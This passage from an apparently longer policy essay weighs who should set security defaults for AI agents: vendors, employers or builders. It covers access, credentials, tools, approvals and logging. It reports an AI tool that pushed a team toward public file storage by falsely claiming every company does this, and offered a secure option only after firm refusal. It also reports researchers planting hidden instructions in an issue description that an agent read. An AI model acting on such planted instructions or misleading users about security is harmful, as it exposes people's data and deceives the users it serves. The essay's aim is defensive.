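| 0.5 | $7,000 + 150e | $22,000 | Above $100 |
| 0.8 | $2,800 + 60e | $35,200 | Above $540 |
| 0.9 | $1,400 + 30e | $39,600 | Above about $1,273 |

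When only a fifth of agents should be public, the closed default is better even if leaks cost nothing, because few builders have to change it. When four-fifths should be public, it is better only if a wrongly open agent costs more than $540 on average, counting those that no stranger ever finds. If one leak costs $150,000, the figure used for Daniel's company, the average reaches $540 when about one in 280 wrongly open agents leaks.

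The result depends heavily on s being larger than t. If both were 0.05, the $540 threshold would rise to $3,140. But s is probably larger because, as noted with Grok Build, people complain when they are locked out but not when strangers can get in. Still, t is above zero, because some visitors leave without complaining and some builders give up. Vendors could estimate both shares by asking a sample of builders who each agent was for and comparing the answers with the agent's settings.

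The costs also fall on different people. Builders pay k, and the vendor notices f when customers leave, but people whose data leaks bear much of e. A vendor that ignored e would choose the open default at p = 0.8, at a cost of $2,800 instead of $35,200. Liability would give the vendor a reason to count e as well.

### How the defaults changed in practice

| Product | Old default | Who could have known | Who changed it | Were existing users covered? |
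|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Apps portals | Lists ignored table permissions | Microsoft; customers who understood the documentation | Microsoft, 2021 | Data feeds yes, ordinary lists no |
| Amazon S3 | Private, but one edit could open a bucket | AWS; bucket owners | AWS, 2018 to 2023 | No |
| Microsoft business logins | Password only | Microsoft, from its records of compromised accounts; administrators | Microsoft, from 2019 | From 2022, with a right to refuse |
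| Copilot Studio | Many early bots needed no login | Microsoft; researchers searching the web | Microsoft, by February 2026 | Unclear |
| Lovable projects | Public | Lovable | Lovable, November 2025 | Not until April 2026 |
| OpenClaw gateway | Could run without a login | Maintainers, but they couldn't see installations | Maintainers, January 2026 | Only those who updated |
| Grok Build | "Anyone with the link", in the account tested | SpaceXSI | No reported change by 12 November 2026 | Only 24 staff apps, which it took down |

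Builders and employers could tighten some of their own settings, but only the supplier could change the defaults for later customers. Customers sometimes had the information too, but even government reviewers missed the Power Apps problem.

Vendors differed most in how they treated existing users. Microsoft's change to the data feeds shows that a vendor can tighten old settings when the danger is serious enough. Most of these cases became known because something leaked, so they can't show how often vendors choose good defaults from the start.

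### The case for the deploying organisation

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". Its best argument is an example about an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The supplier may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a new contract. A platform vendor can't know which commitments each company would let an agent make.

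Even when OpenAI runs the agent, it leaves the customer to decide who may use the agent, what data it may reach and when it needs approval. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this division of responsibility, but much of it is right. An employer that chooses to use an agent and benefits from its work should be responsible for what the agent does.

The employer can be responsible for the outcome while the vendor sets the default. If a vendor ships agents closed, the employer still decides which ones to open. OpenAI wrote its guide for heads of security, who can keep an inventory and test each agent's limits. A clinic with six staff can't do that, and no employer can configure an agent it doesn't know about. Some of Lovable's customers couldn't make a project private without paying.

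### The case for employer templates

Employers could instead give their staff a safe starting point. Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The VibeSec Reckoning*, recommend this after two near misses at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. Someone in its marketing department had used AI tools to build a prototype for assembling videos, and an engineering team was preparing it for wider use. The AI recommended opening the file storage to the public or to anyone with the link, and said every company did this. It offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. The team also caught a service account that could create access tokens for systems the task didn't need.

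Koul and colleagues want templates with private storage and login already set up, plus automatic checks that stop unsafe code from being deployed. They warn that instructions to the AI are not enough, because a user can prompt the model to ignore them. An employer's template can also reflect what the employer knows about its data, which a vendor's general default can't.

Thoughtworks had AI engineers inside its marketing department, though, and few employers do. A template also protects only the people who start from it. Red Access looked for tools that staff had built without telling anyone, and those builders had probably never seen a company template. The first near miss also suggests that a vendor needs to control more than its settings screen, because an AI tool that recommends public storage is in effect proposing a default. Employer templates work best on top of a safe vendor default,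 which also protects people who skip the template.

### The case for making builders choose

An active choice avoids picking one value for everybody. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had used active choice by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan. There was no penalty for ignoring the form, but only 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to a telephone line that employees could call to join, and anyone who did nothing stayed out.

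Enrolment soon after hiring was 28 percentage points higher with the form. Savings three months after hiring matched what employees under the telephone system took 30 months to reach. The form group was hired in the first seven months of 1997 and the telephone group in the same months of 1998, so this wasn't a randomised trial. Other changes to the plan probably made joining more attractive in 1998, so the true effect of the form may be larger.

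Active choice does better in Carroll and colleagues' model when people's needs differ widely and they tend to put decisions off. Both conditions fit the choice of an agent's audience well. In the illustrative example, requiring all 1,000 builders to choose, at $20 each, would cost $20,000. At p = 0.8, this is less than the closed default's $35,200 if everyone chooses correctly. But if one in ten builders of private agents picked "public" by mistake, the closed default would be cheaper whenever e exceeded $760.

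Non-experts lack the knowledge to set some defaults. Marta can say whether her agent is for staff or the public, but not whether it needs a service account. Carroll and colleagues found that a default works better when the planner who sets it knows more than the person choosing, as with a pension's investment funds. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote standing rules had no preselected option and blocked the least overreach, which is another reason for caution.

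Carroll and colleagues suggest requiring employees to choose how much to save for their pensions, but giving them a default fund unless they ask for another. An agent builder could likewise ask "Who is this for?" and set the login itself. The answer choices would have to be plain, such as "only me", "people at my company" and "anyone on the internet", not "anyone with the link".

In the same model, the best default is sometimes one that many people leave. It suits one group and is so unsuitable for others that they change it at once. A closed audience setting could work like this, since the maker of a public game would open it the same day.

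### The risk of driving people to unapproved tools

Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusing requests for agents leads staff to adopt them secretly, leaving the company with no records of them and usually no way to turn them off. Bargury (2024), in *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good*, values some friction because it makes people stop and think, but warns that too much leads them to look for ways around the controls. If a strict default leads Marta to switch from a supervised platform to a personal account, it could make her employees' data less safe than a loose one would.

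The worry is reasonable, but both write from experience and give no figures for how many people a strict default drives away. Both also work for companies that sell products in this market. Most organisations with Microsoft's security defaults kept them, although administrators could switch them off. Individual builders may behave differently, because they can change tools more easily than an organisation can.

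Much depends on whether the restriction lets the builder open an agent with one click or makes her wait three weeks for the IT department. Clinton describes a practical alternative at Anthropic, where compliance staff who weren't engineers built agents on an internal platform that the company could monitor. A vendor that restricts maker credentials should similarly offer a limited account that Marta can set up in minutes.

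The tools that people turn to also need safe defaults. A leave-booking app on a personal Replit account is dangerous partly because apps there are public by default. If a strict vendor loses customers to a looser rival, that is a reason for rules that cover both.

### Exposure

The vendor should set who can use a new agent by default, and that access should be closed. A builder who needs to open the agent to others will usually notice that it is closed, and can change the setting quickly. The administrator should be able to forbid public agents or review them individually. Where no vendor hosts the software, as with OpenClaw, whoever packages it should set the default.

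A tool sold only for making website assistants is an exception, because nearly all its agents should be public. Requiring an active choice is enough there, provided the tool can't connect to private company data.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a builder makes an agent public without understanding the result, as probably happened with some Power Pages sites in 2026. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, suggests that a developer is sometimes not liable for harm if a user deliberately gets around a sound safety design. Excusing the vendor on those grounds seems fair if the screen said that strangers would be able to read patient records, but unfair if the builder followed an error message to make a page work, because the vendor could have predicted that. The vendor should also block public agents from using a person's own login. An agent that needs a database can have a limited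 account.

### Credentials

No single login suits every agent, but the vendor can tell whether an agent answers people or runs on a schedule, so it can set a default for each type. Chat agents should start with the end user's credentials. Scheduled agents should have their own accounts, and the administrator should decide what those accounts may access. On this view, an agent that other people use should never default to its builder's login.

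Clinton points out that accountability is clear when an agent has a single-purpose account or when a person at a keyboard directs it, but unclear when the agent carries someone's access into systems that person isn't watching. Marta's agent does this with maker credentials. OpenAI also holds a platform responsible for protecting the logins it stores and enforcing the access they give.

Sometimes colleagues legitimately need information that their own accounts can't reach, as Duffy's did. The administrator, or the manager responsible for the data, should then approve a shared account with narrow access. The data belongs to the organisation, so the builder shouldn't make that decision alone. In a small firm the owner will decide, and will need the vendor to explain the choice in plain language.

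### Tool access

The builder knows what the agent has to do, so the builder should choose its tools, starting from a list that has none for editing, sending or deleting. The administrator should set the outer limit on which tools the builder can choose. According to Clinton, Claude Cowork works partly this way, with an administrator enabling each connection and each user then authorising their own account. Administrators can also remove single actions, such as deleting records.

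The vendor has to enforce limits on what an agent may do with ordinary code. Michael and Roesner classify permission systems by how they enforce such limits, and some of the weaker systems rely on the agent to comply. If a hosted platform works this way, the builder can't fix it.

Dozens of separate switches would be hard to manage. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's detailed rules apply at several levels in a complicated order of priority, which makes mistakes more likely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that people could spend a lot of time managing agents' permissions under existing systems. A few groups, such as "look up", "edit", "send" and "delete", would give most builders enough control, though the data an agent can look up would still need separate limits.

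An unchanged tool list can also become unsafe when the agent gets a new model. Anthropic had an agent that read production logs, posted in Slack and drafted reports during security incidents. In November 2025 the company gave it a newer model but kept the same tools and instructions. The agent then found the cause of a fault and, for the first time, asked another agent over Slack to write the fix. A person reviewed the code before it went live, so the existing limits still worked. Vendors that pick the model automatically, as HubSpot does for its Breeze agents, should retest the default tools with each new model and tell administrators if the risk has changed.

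### Approval prompts

The vendor should at first require approval for paying, deleting and sending information outside the organisation, because these actions are hard to undo. The deploying organisation should then adjust this list, since it knows which actions commit it to something, as the subscription example shows. HubSpot already requires approval by default when someone creates a Breeze agent, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

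Automatic agents are the main difficulty because there may be nobody there to answer. The vendor could hold the action as a draft until a reviewer returns. The organisation should choose that reviewer, who should not be the person making the request.

Approval also shouldn't make the user responsible for everything that follows. One development team told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tagged a software problem for the team's agent had consented to everything the agent did next. But in earlier tests, the researchers had hidden instructions in a problem's description so that the agent could read them and the user couldn't see them. If the vendor's screen leaves out information the user needs to make the decision, the vendor should be responsible for the result.

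### Logging

The vendor should provide basic logging and have it on from the start, because a builder has little reason to think about logs until something goes wrong. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on how agents should gain access to other companies' platforms, also holds the agent's provider responsible for missing logs. OpenAI's minimum is a record of who started the task, which agent acted, what it did, what it acted on, any approvals, and the result, with sensitive content limited to what is needed.

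The employer should also decide whether to keep the conversations, and for how long. Defaults for this differ, even between products from the same vendor. Once an organisation turns on Claude Cowork's activity feed, it includes the text of users' prompts by default, while Claude Code's leaves that text out unless someone enables it. For an HR agent like Marta's, the better default is to leave the prompt text out.

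Investigators may need the text of conversations to work out how an attacker misled the agent, so an employer could keep it in the log for a few weeks and let only a few people read it. Someone who builds alone has no investigators and will probably never open the log, so the vendor has to watch for obvious signs of trouble, such as a stranger downloading a whole table.
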